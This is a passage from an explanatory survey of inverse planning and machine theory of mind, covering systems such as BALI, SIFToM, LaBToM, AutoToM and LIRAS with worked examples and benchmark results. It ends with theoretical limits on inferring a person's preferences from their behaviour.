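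The researchers built much of the model by hand. They decided which actions were important enough to mention, and they had to adjust the speaker model for the household to allow for people who ask the assistant to fetch everything when sharing the work would be faster. CLIPS also lists every possible goal and command, which would be impractical in a less restricted setting.

### Asking and waiting

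In Ana's kitchen, the robot could ask which bowl she wants. If asking takes one step and she answers, the total is 1 + 4 = 5 steps, compared with 6 for the mixing bowl. Asking is worthwhile here if it takes less than two steps. Without the mixing bowl, the limit would be three. Waiting can work just as well if Ana's next action will show which bowl she wants, as filling a pan with water would. But if she is about to wash her hands, the robot loses a step and learns nothing.

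CLIPS cannot ask questions. It also scores every action as if the assistant would know the goal from the next step on, a shortcut called the QMDP approximation. A one-step wait would therefore score 5 even if Ana were about to wash her hands. A robot that learned nothing from the wait would calculate the same score for waiting a step later, and could keep waiting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut can cause problems, and propose a planner that considers what each action or question would reveal.

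Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a cooking assistant called BALI that does ask. The person states a loose preference, such as "a quick Italian dinner", and starts to cook. BALI measures its uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one goal is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when n goals are equally likely. It asks a question when

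entropy > interruption cost × log(number of plausible goals)

The interruption cost is highest just after a question and then falls, which keeps the robot from asking too often. With probabilities of 0.25 for soup and 0.75 for salad, the entropy is 81% of its maximum, so BALI would ask if the cost were below 0.81. It chooses a question by estimating how much the possible answers would reduce the entropy. The rule doesn't account for the harm a mistake would do, so a robot following it would ask about a garnish as readily as about an ingredient that could make Ana ill.

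In 967 simulated meals, BALI asked about two questions per meal. Asking questions raised the share of steps on which its top guess was correct from 57.5% to 75.2%. The robot's unhelpful steps fell from 4.9 to 4.1 per meal, or to 3.1 with a larger language model. In *MIGU* (2026), a robot that receives a spoken instruction and a pointing gesture faces a similar choice between acting on its best interpretation and asking a yes-or-no question, which carries a penalty.

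### When the speaker means something else

The robot in Ana's kitchen nearly ruled out a sandwich because people making sandwiches seldom ask for bowls. But if Ana also calls plates "bowls", she is as likely to ask for bowls when making a sandwich as when making the other meals, and the probability of a sandwich should be 0.20 instead of 0.01. CLIPS also treats each utterance as fresh evidence, so if Ana asked again because the robot hadn't moved, the probability of a sandwich would fall even further, to about 0.0003.

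Speakers also differ in how much they leave unsaid. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models adapt to this. Two speakers give instructions for building with coloured blocks, and sometimes leave out a colour or a number. One speaker's missing detail always matches the structure just built, while the other's matches in only 4 of 12 cases. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. Asking therefore guarantees a net 5 points, and guessing is better only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right, so the best policy is to guess with the first speaker and ask the second.

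| Language model | Questions to the reliable speaker | Questions to the unreliable speaker | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89% |

None of these models, all from 2025, came close to that policy. Yet in a separate test, GPT-5.1 and Gemini gave clearly lower confidence ratings when the unreliable speaker left something out. An inverse planner could treat the type of speaker as another unknown. If it considered only these two types, a single wrong guess would rule out the reliable one, and the planner would ask rather than guess from then on. It would still make mistakes with a third type that nobody had included.

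### Robots and real speakers

A robot may also mishear an instruction. *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses inverse planning to interpret unclear speech. In a demonstration with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, a person put a bowl and milk on the table and asked for the cereal. The speech recogniser returned "Can you pass the CD box?" There was no CD in sight, so the system inferred what the person was probably making and fetched the cereal box.

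SIFToM does this extra work only when the transcript does not yield a valid request with high enough probability. This saves time, but SIFToM would miss a high-confidence transcription error, such as "potato" for "tomato" in a kitchen that has both.

The researchers filmed 36 breakfast scenes and added household noise. SIFToM identified the right task in 83% of them and Google's Gemini Pro, given the same video, in 64%, a difference of seven scenes. People got all of them right. In a larger simulated test, SIFToM was right 74% of the time, Gemini 70% and people 80%. However, about 70% of SIFToM's wrong guesses still contributed to the person's goal, compared with under 40% for the other systems.

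More recent in-person tests have been very small. Ghose and colleagues ran BALI on a real robot arm with three members of their own research group, and BALI took 12 to 14 seconds to process each step. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had five graduate students build a block structure with a robot. Each partner saw the target from only one side. The robot needed fewer steps and earned higher trust ratings when it inferred the student's view than when it did not. With this inference, it also did better than a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

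Both systems replace the planner in the likelihood with a language model. In the block task, the system uses one query to predict what the student would do under each candidate view and another to compare the prediction with what the student did. Using a language model avoids solving a planning problem for every goal, but the assumptions about the person are no longer written in a readable formula. Ghose and colleagues list the variability and opacity of language-model scores among BALI's limitations.

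### Sentences about what someone believes

People also describe one another's beliefs, as in "she thinks the key might be in box 2". Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, present a program, LaBToM, that judges how well such a sentence fits a person's behaviour. A language model translates the sentence into a formal statement:

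believes(player, might(a key is in box 2))

This statement is true if the player assigns a probability of at least 0.20 to a key being in box 2. The threshold is 0.30 for "may", 0.70 for "likely", 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "must". On this account, a player knows something if they believe it and it is true.

An inverse planner then infers what the player believes. It lists every combination of goal, initial belief and arrangement of keys, between 120 and 5,940 combinations per maze, and weighs each one by the player's actions. To keep the list finite, each initial belief divides the player's probability into thirds. Suppose the planner gives these posteriors for the player's belief about box 2:

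| Probability the player gives to box 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The sentence with "might" is true in the last three cases, so its probability is 0.6. "She thinks the key is in box 2" is true only in the last case, so its probability is 0.1. Working in thirds makes the model coarse. For beliefs at the start of a maze, for example, "likely" and "must" have the same effect, because only a probability of 1 passes either threshold.

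LaBToM then adjusts the result as if the sentence had started at 50% probability. A sentence that was 70% probable both before and after the player moved scores 0.5, because the player's behaviour gave no evidence for or against it. The adjusted scores fit people's ratings better than the unadjusted probabilities do.

In the experiment, 42 people watched a player search boxes for keys and wrote sentences about what the player believed, both at the start and when the animation stopped. Another 198 people rated a selection of these sentences, including some that the researchers had moved to mazes where they were implausible. The table shows correlations with the average ratings.

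| Model | All sentences | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Player heads for the gem without planning | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Player already knows where the keys are | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best prompt | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The version in which the player already knows everything is equivalent to the model in an earlier paper by the same group, *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024). The version without planning does worst on initial beliefs, which an observer has to infer from the player's route. For example, when the player walks away from box 3, both people and LaBToM rate "the player believes that box 3 is empty" as more likely than not. If the player then finds box 2 empty and comes back, that rating falls. The rating for the player's initial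 belief falls less, because the player may have been sure that box 3 was empty or may just have thought box 2 was more promising.

The researchers chose the thresholds and β to maximise these correlations, which favours LaBToM. The least favourable thresholds they could find near their starting values still gave a correlation of 0.71. The two language models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

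Some of LaBToM's errors come from translation. A small language model with 8 billion parameters translated 91% of the sentences acceptably when the program restricted its output to valid statements. This fell to 42% when the model had to translate directly into comparisons of probabilities, without words such as "might". With translations written by hand, LaBToM's overall correlation rose to 0.81.

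LaBToM's biggest failure was on sentences about what the player knew at the start, where the correlation was only 0.31 even with the hand-written translations. If a player walks confidently past two boxes to a third, LaBToM counts a correct belief about the third box as knowledge. But people tended to say the player did not know what was in the box before looking inside.

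## Language models that write the agent model

LaBToM could list every combination of goal, belief and keys because its designers knew what the mazes contained. All the systems so far depend on someone foreseeing the situation. The program for Ana's lunch has no entry for a friend across town, so its author would have to add one by hand, along with a value for the friend's company. Researchers now use language models to fill such gaps, because the models have learned from a vast amount of text about lunches, friends and errands.

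Some systems use a language model to supply the hypotheses and probabilities for Bayes' rule. Others use it to write the whole program, then run a separate inference engine on that program. The choice affects how much of the reasoning a person can read afterwards.

### Asking for hypotheses and likelihoods

Suppose the onlooker asks a language model why someone might walk past a noodle bar to a distant café, how common each reason is, and how likely a person with that reason would be to take the walk. With invented answers, the calculation looks like this:

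| Suggested reason | Prior | Probability of the walk | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers salad | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| She is meeting a friend at the café | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| She prefers noodles and is wandering | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The list now includes the friend without the programmer having to add them. But the 0.70 is no longer calculated from utilities, a penalty for walking and β. An inspector may think the language model underestimated how tiring the walk is, but there is no penalty to adjust, so they can only overwrite the 0.70 or reword the question.

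Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate this scheme for stories that end in a question about someone's mind. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees a batch of fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet with them. Does she believe the roses are fresh? AutoToM works as follows:

1. **Extract the facts.** A language model identifies the person in question and lists the states, actions and utterances in order.
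2. **Propose variables.** It picks the fewest mental variables that might answer the question, from a menu of goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other minds. At first it considers only the last moment of the story.
3. **Propose values.** It suggests a few possibilities for each variable, such as "Kavya believes the roses are fresh", and the program drops any that are very unlikely.
4. **Infer.** The language model estimates each probability the calculation needs, such as that of Kavya's action given her belief and goal. The program combines these into a posterior.
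5. **Revise.** If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds whichever variable helps most. If that isn't enough, it brings in the previous moment of the story and repeats the process.

To decide when to stop, AutoToM gives each model a score:

score = −entropy of the answer − 0.02 × number of mental variables

The program accepts an answer once the score reaches −0.693, the score for an even split between two answers if there were no penalty for variables. For Kavya, the initial model covers what she observes and believes but leaves out what she does. It gives each answer a probability of 0.50 and scores −0.733, which is just too low. The revised model adds her goal and her use of the roses. The probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 0.97, the score rises to −0.195, and the program stops. The threshold is lenient, since a probability of about 0.67 would have been enough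 with three variables and two possible answers.

A more certain answer scores higher, whether or not it is more accurate. With preferences as the only variable, Ana's walk gives salad a probability of 0.976, and the model scores −0.13. Adding the possibility that she thinks the noodle bar is closed lowers the probability to 0.80 and the score to −0.54. AutoToM would therefore keep the simpler model, although 0.80 is the better answer if Ana could well be mistaken.

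### What AutoToM gets right and what it costs

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the language model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The middle column gives the results when the researchers specified the variables for each benchmark by hand.

| Benchmark | Subject | AutoToM | Variables chosen by hand | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | Where characters think an object is | 88.3 | 88.8 | 77.0 |
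| BigToM | One character's beliefs and actions | 86.9 | 86.8 | 82.4 |
| MMToM-QA | A person searching an apartment, in video and text | 75.5 | 79.8 | 44.0 |
| MuMA-ToM | People interacting, in video and text | 81.4 | 84.0 | 63.6 |
| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about beliefs, up to four levels | 72.5 | 74.0 | 50.0 |
| Average | | 80.9 | 82.7 | 63.4 |

Automating the choice of variables lowered performance by less than two percentage points on average, which is the best evidence that people don't need to make this choice for every new story. However, the stories were mostly generated from templates, so they may be more uniform than real situations.

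AutoToM's advantage over language models alone is uneven. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 86.3% on BigToM, almost the same as AutoToM. On the hardest Hi-ToM questions, with four levels of belief, AutoToM got 55% right and GPT-4o got 25%. But SimToM, a much simpler method that prompts the language model to take the character's perspective, got 57.5%. AutoToM also missed 7% of the ToMi questions about where an object really was, all of which GPT-4o answered correctly.

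AutoToM made about 30 calls to the language model and used 11,300 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) on an average question. Much of its saving in computation comes from ignoring irrelevant steps in the story. In one MMToM-QA question, Mark has looked for salmon in the stove and four cabinets and is about to open the microwave. The story has 23 steps, but the last one is enough to give a probability of 0.998 that he thinks the salmon is in the microwave. When the researchers made AutoToM use every step of every story, its average accuracy fell to 78.0% and it used nearly twice as many tokens. On MMToM-QA, the number of calls rose from 31 to 117 per question. Using only the last step took less computation but reduced average accuracy to 68.7%.

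AutoToM leaves a readable record of its variables, its hypotheses in plain English and the probability of each step. A reader can see that a belief was missing or that a hypothesis was irrelevant, and Zhang and colleagues report both kinds of error. They also found that the language model's likelihoods could be inaccurate when several hypotheses were similar. These inaccuracies are harder to detect because the record doesn't show how the model arrived at each likelihood.

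### Better arithmetic and better likelihoods

AutoToM changes several things at once, so its scores don't show how much of its performance comes from calculating the posterior outside the language model. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tests this more directly. In the task, a person walks through connected rooms towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, turns back and eats at a Chinese one. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes. The hypothesis that best fits this route is that the person likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican.

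GPT-4o estimated how likely each action was under each hypothesis, and Bayes' rule combined the estimates to give this hypothesis a probability of 0.48. GPT-4o gave it 0.12 when a single prompt told it to reason step by step, and 0.01 when it answered directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, the full method correctly lowered the probability to 0.003.

The researchers then tried ten routes and seven language models. When Bayes' rule was computed outside the language model, the results of all seven correlated with those of an ideal Bayesian observer at 0.55 or higher. When the language models applied Bayes' rule themselves, only three showed a significant correlation. GPT-4o, the strongest, did about as well either way. Newer models may therefore need less help with the arithmetic, though GPT-4o still benefited from having to consider each hypothesis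 separately.

In a more open-ended example, Carol wants to know what food her colleague Alice likes. Alice eats plain food in three scenes out of four, but only because she is ill or has little choice. When asked directly, the language model gave a probability of 0.62 to hypotheses that she prefers plain or comfort food, and 0.05 to two of her actual preferences, Thai and Indian food. The full method gave those two preferences 0.37. This is a single story, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

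Gelpí and colleagues warn that language models may propose biased or stereotyped hypotheses. For example, a language model asked why someone chose a salad might suggest a diet more readily for Ana than for a man. Someone reading the list of hypotheses could spot this bias, but it would be much harder to spot if it only raised a likelihood from 0.5 to 0.7.

Another way to improve such systems is to train the language model that supplies the likelihoods. This is expensive for a very large model, so Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained a small one on 1,000 simulated household videos and used it to correct a large one:

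P(action) ∝ P(action, large model) × P(action, trained small model) ÷ P(action, untrained small model)

Suppose the large model gives opening a cabinet a probability of 0.2, and training has raised the small model's probability for that action from 0.1 to 0.3. Because training tripled the small model's probability, the method triples the large model's to 0.6, then rescales the probabilities of all the actions so that they add up to 1. The result combines the large model's general knowledge with what the small model has learned about how people search apartments.

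With a large model of 405 billion parameters, this method answered 81.3% of the MMToM-QA questions correctly. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 76.7%, and people scored 93.0%. The large model scored 69.4% without the correction, and the trained small model scored 75.7% on its own. Accuracy stayed at about 80% when the researchers moved the scenes to settings such as outer space and a medieval castle. But each likelihood now comes from three neural networks, so it is even harder to explain why an action received a particular probability.

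The block-building robot that Mangalindan and colleagues tested in 2026 also gets its likelihoods from a language model, GPT-5.4 nano. Each of the student's four possible target views starts with a probability of 0.25, and the average probability of the correct one rose at both updates. The students and the robot needed an average of 5.2 steps with this inference and 6.4 without it, but the difference is small for a study with five participants.

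In simulation, two language-model planners working together finished six of ten structures, while two policies trained by reinforcement learning finished all ten. But people found the trained policy frustrating, and four of the five students gave up on it. One part of the robot's reasoning is still ordinary code that anyone can check. Before the arm moves, a set of rules confirms that the piece is available, fits in the space and has something underneath it.

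### Programs written to order

A language model can also write down the assumptions from which the likelihoods follow. Chandra and colleagues gave DeepSeek v4 a short story and the manual for memo, their language for reasoning about minds. In the story, Travis lives in San Diego and wants to visit Rachel, who studies at a University of California campus. He looks up which one and buys a plane ticket. The question is whether he thinks she studies at Irvine.

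DeepSeek v4 listed nine campuses and three ways to travel, and gave each combination a utility. It then wrote a memo program in which Rachel is equally likely to be at any campus, Travis knows which one, and he uses the Boltzmann rule to choose how to travel. The table shows four of the nine campuses. The values in the last two columns follow from the program's numbers at β = 1.

| Campus | Drive | Train | Plane | Probability that he flies | Posterior |
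|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 5 | 2 | −5 | 0.00004 | 0.00001 |
| Irvine | 4 | 2 | −2 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| Santa Barbara | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Berkeley | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

The answer is that he almost certainly doesn't. Every assumption behind that answer is written in the program. A reader who thinks the campuses differ in size, or that flying to Santa Barbara is less convenient than the table suggests, can change the number and run the program again. The language model also doesn't have to program Bayesian inference, because memo already contains it.

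This was a demonstration without accuracy scores. For a question about driving times, which doesn't involve anyone's beliefs, the language model appropriately wrote plain Python instead of memo. The program printed in the paper defines `dartmouth_driving_time` but then compares `dartmouth_time`, which is undefined, so it would stop with an error.

The demonstration builds on a system that researchers did compare with people, in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025). Participants read stories about who had beaten whom in tug-of-war, canoe racing or biathlon, then judged how strong the athletes were, how hard they had tried and who would win next. For each story, the language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a WebPPL program. It first turned the results and questions into code, calling functions it had not yet written, then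 described in English what affects what, and finally wrote those functions.

In the hardest version, other people had added their own remarks, for example that an athlete called Ness had just had an energy drink. No hand-written model of tug-of-war would include energy drinks, but the language model added a line that multiplies by 1.3 the pulling strength of anyone who has had one.

The programs' answers generally agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other. They were closer to people's answers than Llama's direct answers were, especially on the stories with added remarks, though the two methods did about equally well on the biathlon. The human judgements were noisy, and only 20 people judged the stories with remarks. Wong and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which they expect to give better direct answers and write better programs.

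### LIRAS in four stages

Athletes' strength and effort are simpler than plans and mistaken beliefs. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, apply the same idea to inverse planning. Their system, LIRAS, receives written instructions and an animation, and uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model that accepts images, for the first three of its four stages:

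1. **Write the world.** The language model turns the instructions into PDDL, stating what kinds of objects exist and what each action requires and changes.
2. **Write the agent.** It fills in a form that describes what the person can see, want and believe.
3. **Read the animation.** It examines each frame one square at a time and records what is there. The program then works out which action leads from each frame to the next.
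4. **Infer.** An engine based on Sequential Inverse Plan Search goes through every combination of goals, rewards, costs and initial beliefs on the form. It weights each combination by the Boltzmann probability of the person's actions.

For the food-truck animations of Baker and colleagues, the form from the second stage would look roughly like this:

```
can see:      part of the map
hidden:       food trucks, in the parking spots
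view blocked: by buildings
goals:        Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food
cost:         1 for each step
temperature:  1
question:     beliefs and rewards
```

The temperature is 1/β, and the prompt specifies a default of 1. This form and the PDDL file contain most of what a programmer would otherwise write by hand.

Ying and colleagues compared LIRAS with people's judgements in three settings. The first is the food trucks. In the second, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain and may collect packages on the way, and the observer infers how tiring each terrain is and how much the astronaut values each package. The third is the maze with doors, keys and gems, in several versions with different rules. The table shows correlations with people's average judgements. "No engine" means that Gemini received the program LIRAS had written but had to answer the question itself. OpenAI's o3 is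 a reasoning model.

| Judgement | LIRAS | No engine | o3 | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Maze: a key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Maze: a door needs two keys | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
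| Maze: keys are reusable | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Maze: key and door differ in colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Maze: two players cooperate | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

The "no engine" column shows that writing the program wasn't enough on the food trucks, where Gemini did no better when it could read the program than when it couldn't. The comparison used only this small model, so it doesn't show whether a stronger one could have reasoned from the same program to the right answer.

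LIRAS's lead over o3 is less general. LIRAS had higher correlations, with clearly separate 95% confidence intervals, for both food-truck judgements and for the value of the astronaut's packages. o3 had slightly higher correlations for the cost of terrain, for keys and doors of different colours, and for cooperating players. LIRAS was more consistent, with no correlation below 0.74, while o3's ranged from 0.33 to 0.81.

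The maze with reusable keys shows how a written rule can change an inference. In one animation, the player walks up a few squares and turns right, towards gem B and a blue key. If each key works only once, gem B is the best explanation, because a player who wanted one of the other gems would have fetched a nearer key. If keys are reusable, the blue key would open both doors on the way to gem A. Under that rule, people and LIRAS rated A and B about equally likely, while the other systems still favoured B. Making keys reusable in a PDDL program takes only a small change to what happens to a key after it opens a door, and the planner works out the consequences.

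Some of o3's difficulty may have come from reading the animations. LIRAS examined each square separately, whereas o3 had to interpret whole frames, and the researchers did not report how o3 would have done if given the squares as text. The comparison models all date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The results are good evidence that a small language model gains a great deal from an inference engine, but little evidence of how today's best models would compare with LIRAS.

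LIRAS did about as well as the hand-written program of Baker and colleagues on beliefs (0.80 against 0.78) but worse on desires (0.75 against 0.91). The figures are not exactly comparable, because Baker and colleagues left out five scenarios and cross-validated their results. The comparison suggests that writing the model automatically still loses some accuracy in a situation that experts have modelled carefully.

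### Programs that run and are still wrong

LIRAS sometimes produced code with syntax errors or added objects that weren't in the maze. Ying and colleagues checked the output and asked for new versions until the whole system ran to the end. Wong and colleagues similarly used the first program that ran and returned an answer.

A program that runs may still misstate the situation, and this is harder to notice than a crash. In Wong and colleagues' study, the English description sometimes said that the winner depended on a team's average speed, while the code did not compute an average. In another story, an athlete pulled a shoulder muscle in the first match, and the programs often failed to carry the injury over to later matches until the researchers supplied ready-made functions for reasoning about time. The language model was also strongly influenced by the example programs in its prompt and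 had trouble inventing new kinds of parts. A reader could find any of these mistakes by comparing the code with the story, but the automatic check did not test for them.

Mistakes in reading the scene can also make later steps fail. Ying and colleagues tried to run AutoToM on their mazes by having language models describe the animations. For the animation with gems A and B, GPT-4o's description made it impossible for any inference method to recover the right answer, because it said the player had collected two blue keys when the player had only walked a few squares.

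LIRAS avoids some of these errors by working only in grid worlds. It could not examine a photograph of a street one square at a time, and its version of PDDL cannot describe continuous movement. Its designers also say it doesn't yet handle competition between agents well.

Having a language model write the program saves people from modelling each new situation by hand, but the inference takes as much computing as before. If the form lists three goals, 20 patterns of reward, five sets of costs and ten initial beliefs, the engine must follow 3,000 combinations through every step. The instructions also have to be unusually complete. Ying and colleagues specified for LIRAS the size of the grid, the possible actions and that people cannot walk through buildings, which human observers would have taken for granted.

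## What behaviour alone cannot settle

If we doubt the utilities in the program for Ana's lunch, we can watch her choose more lunches. The line of code that turns utilities into choices is harder to check. We see only the behaviour that Ana's wants and her way of pursuing them produce together, so a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other.

Inferring what a person wants from behaviour alone raises three problems. Several accounts of what the person wants may predict exactly the same behaviour. A slight error in the assumed link between wants and actions can distort the conclusions. And a reward function that predicts every choice may still not describe what the person values.

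### The same walk from opposite tastes

In the lunch program, the Ana who prefers salad goes to the café with probability 0.731. Two quite different people would do the same (the values include the cost of the walk):

| Ana | Value of the bar | Value of the café | How she chooses | Probability that she goes far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seeks what she values | 0 | 1 | in proportion to exp(value) | 0.731 |
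| avoids what she values | 0 | −1 | in proportion to exp(−value) | 0.731 |
| has a habit and no preferences | – | – | with fixed probabilities | 0.731 |

Observing more of Ana's lunches would never change the relative probabilities of these three versions of Ana from their prior values. Yet an assistant that wanted to help should bring salad to the first Ana and noodles to the second, and for the third the choice makes no difference.

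*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. It proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed behaviour, so every reward function fits that behaviour.

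The theorem grants the observer complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. The stakes are also high. If the observer assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. (Regret is the shortfall from the best the assistant could have done.)

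### Why simpler explanations do not win

Most people would dismiss the Ana who avoids what she likes as contrived, and would expect a preference for simple explanations to get rid of her. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take the simplest explanation of the behaviour. Running its planner on its reward generates the behaviour, so a program for the behaviour alone need be only slightly longer than the explanation.
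2. A few more lines turn that program into a degenerate explanation. One version pairs a planner that ignores its input with a reward of zero everywhere. Another pairs a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
3. The degenerate explanations are therefore within a few lines of the simplest one.

If the simplest explanation of Ana took 10,000 lines, a degenerate one might take 10,010. A realistic explanation would probably be longer, because it also has to specify which of her choices were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally. They cite an experiment in which irrelevant digits changed what people would pay for goods, and changed it more for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that ideas of what counts as rational differ between cultures and individuals, and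 even in the same person from day to day. The program would have to include all of this detail. Even if a realistic explanation turned out to be short, simplicity would at best rank it level with the degenerate ones.

Reversing the reward doesn't depend on that informal step. Two minus signs, one in the planner and one in the reward, turn any explanation into its opposite and add almost nothing to its length. The proofs do assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in all the familiar ones.

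Setting β to −1 and reversing the utilities in Ana's program leaves every probability unchanged, so only the sign of β rules out her having the opposite preferences. The systems described so far assume that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because it is a view about what behaviour is sensible, which no observation can establish. People often agree about what others want, so they must share many such assumptions. The theorem is therefore no objection to an inverse planner that starts from stated assumptions about how people choose, but it shows that a system without any such assumptions cannot learn both the planner and the reward from behaviour.

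*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by a co-author of the paper, compares the problem to two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data will change the theories' relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice because either can be used to make predictions. The uncertainty does matter for an assistant that has to decide which lunch to bring.

### Evidence other than choices

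Knowing how someone reached a decision can help us distinguish explanations that predict all the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house. Bob could beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he is betting as if he had them. Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to hold that pair. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and believe he has the pair because he seems confident. These motives are exact opposites in this hand. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we might see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether she called expecting to win or to lose. That only works if we know what each part of the procedure represents, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

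Ana could also say that she likes salad. Such statements are very useful to the systems that combine words with actions, but speaking is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it. Someone still has to assume that Ana's statements about what she wants are usually true.

### What a known choice rule leaves open

Suppose we accept the Boltzmann rule with a positive β. Some ambiguity remains, though of a milder kind. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), which restates a result that econometricians published in 2002, behaviour in one environment fixes the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". Two reward functions R and R′ lead to the same behaviour if, for some function Φ that gives each state a number,

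R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor and s′ is the state that follows s. Say that Ana can walk to the café directly or through a park, and that γ = 0.9. Now add 9 to her reward for entering the park and subtract 10 from her reward for leaving it. From her office, the later loss is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two changes cancel and she behaves exactly as before.

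This does no harm while nothing else changes, because both rewards rank all her possible plans in the same order. But if a café opened in the park and she no longer had to leave, the altered reward would wrongly predict that she would love to eat there. Watching her in several environments can remove much of this ambiguity, but it could never rule out the Ana who avoids what she values, because that Ana behaves like the ordinary Ana in every environment.

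The discount factor and the person's beliefs are often unknown as well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work on this problem in economics and machine learning. Rewards, beliefs and discounting cannot all be recovered from choices without further restrictions. Ana's mistaken belief about the closed noodle bar was a small example of this problem. Beliefs can be recovered if the reward is already known, and experiments that vary the environment may help. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) similarly concludes that behaviour only partly determines an agent's picture of the world, which limits how well an observer can predict the agent in new situations.

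### Good predictions from the wrong motive

An observer who has settled on a choice rule may have misspecified it, meaning that the rule doesn't match how the person really decides. In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans warned that a system trained to predict actions gets no direct signal when it misunderstands the reasons for them. Someone who keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords might appear to enjoy resetting them, since standard models of belief don't cover forgetting one string of characters while remembering another.

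Their most worrying example is a person who does 99 days of boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person likes boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all 100, but if small errors elsewhere made it wrong on two days, it would be less accurate than the model with the wrong motive. A helper that chose the more accurate model would then offer the person more boring work.

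The available data make it even harder to infer goals from behaviour. Online services mostly record short periods from many people's lives, or only the part of a life that happens online. These records might show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the job that followed. Steinhardt and Evans considered the objection that how someone works would reveal their goal. They replied that in language modelling, simple statistical models had predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure, so the model with the better explanation doesn't always make better predictions.

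### How much error a choice rule can tolerate

Let f and g be functions from rewards to behaviour, where f is the choice rule the observer assumes and g is the one the person follows. If the true reward is R, the observer sees g(R) and infers a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R). We call f robust to the error of assuming it when the person follows g if R̂ is always close enough to R.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) first count an inferred reward R̂ as close enough if it has the same optimal plans as the true reward R. By this standard, an observer who assumes that people choose optimally can tolerate no error in that assumption. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule can tolerate any actual decision rule g that gives every action some chance and makes the best actions the most probable. People who give in to temptation may violate this condition,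 because at the door of the doughnut shop their most probable action is not the best one by their own standards.

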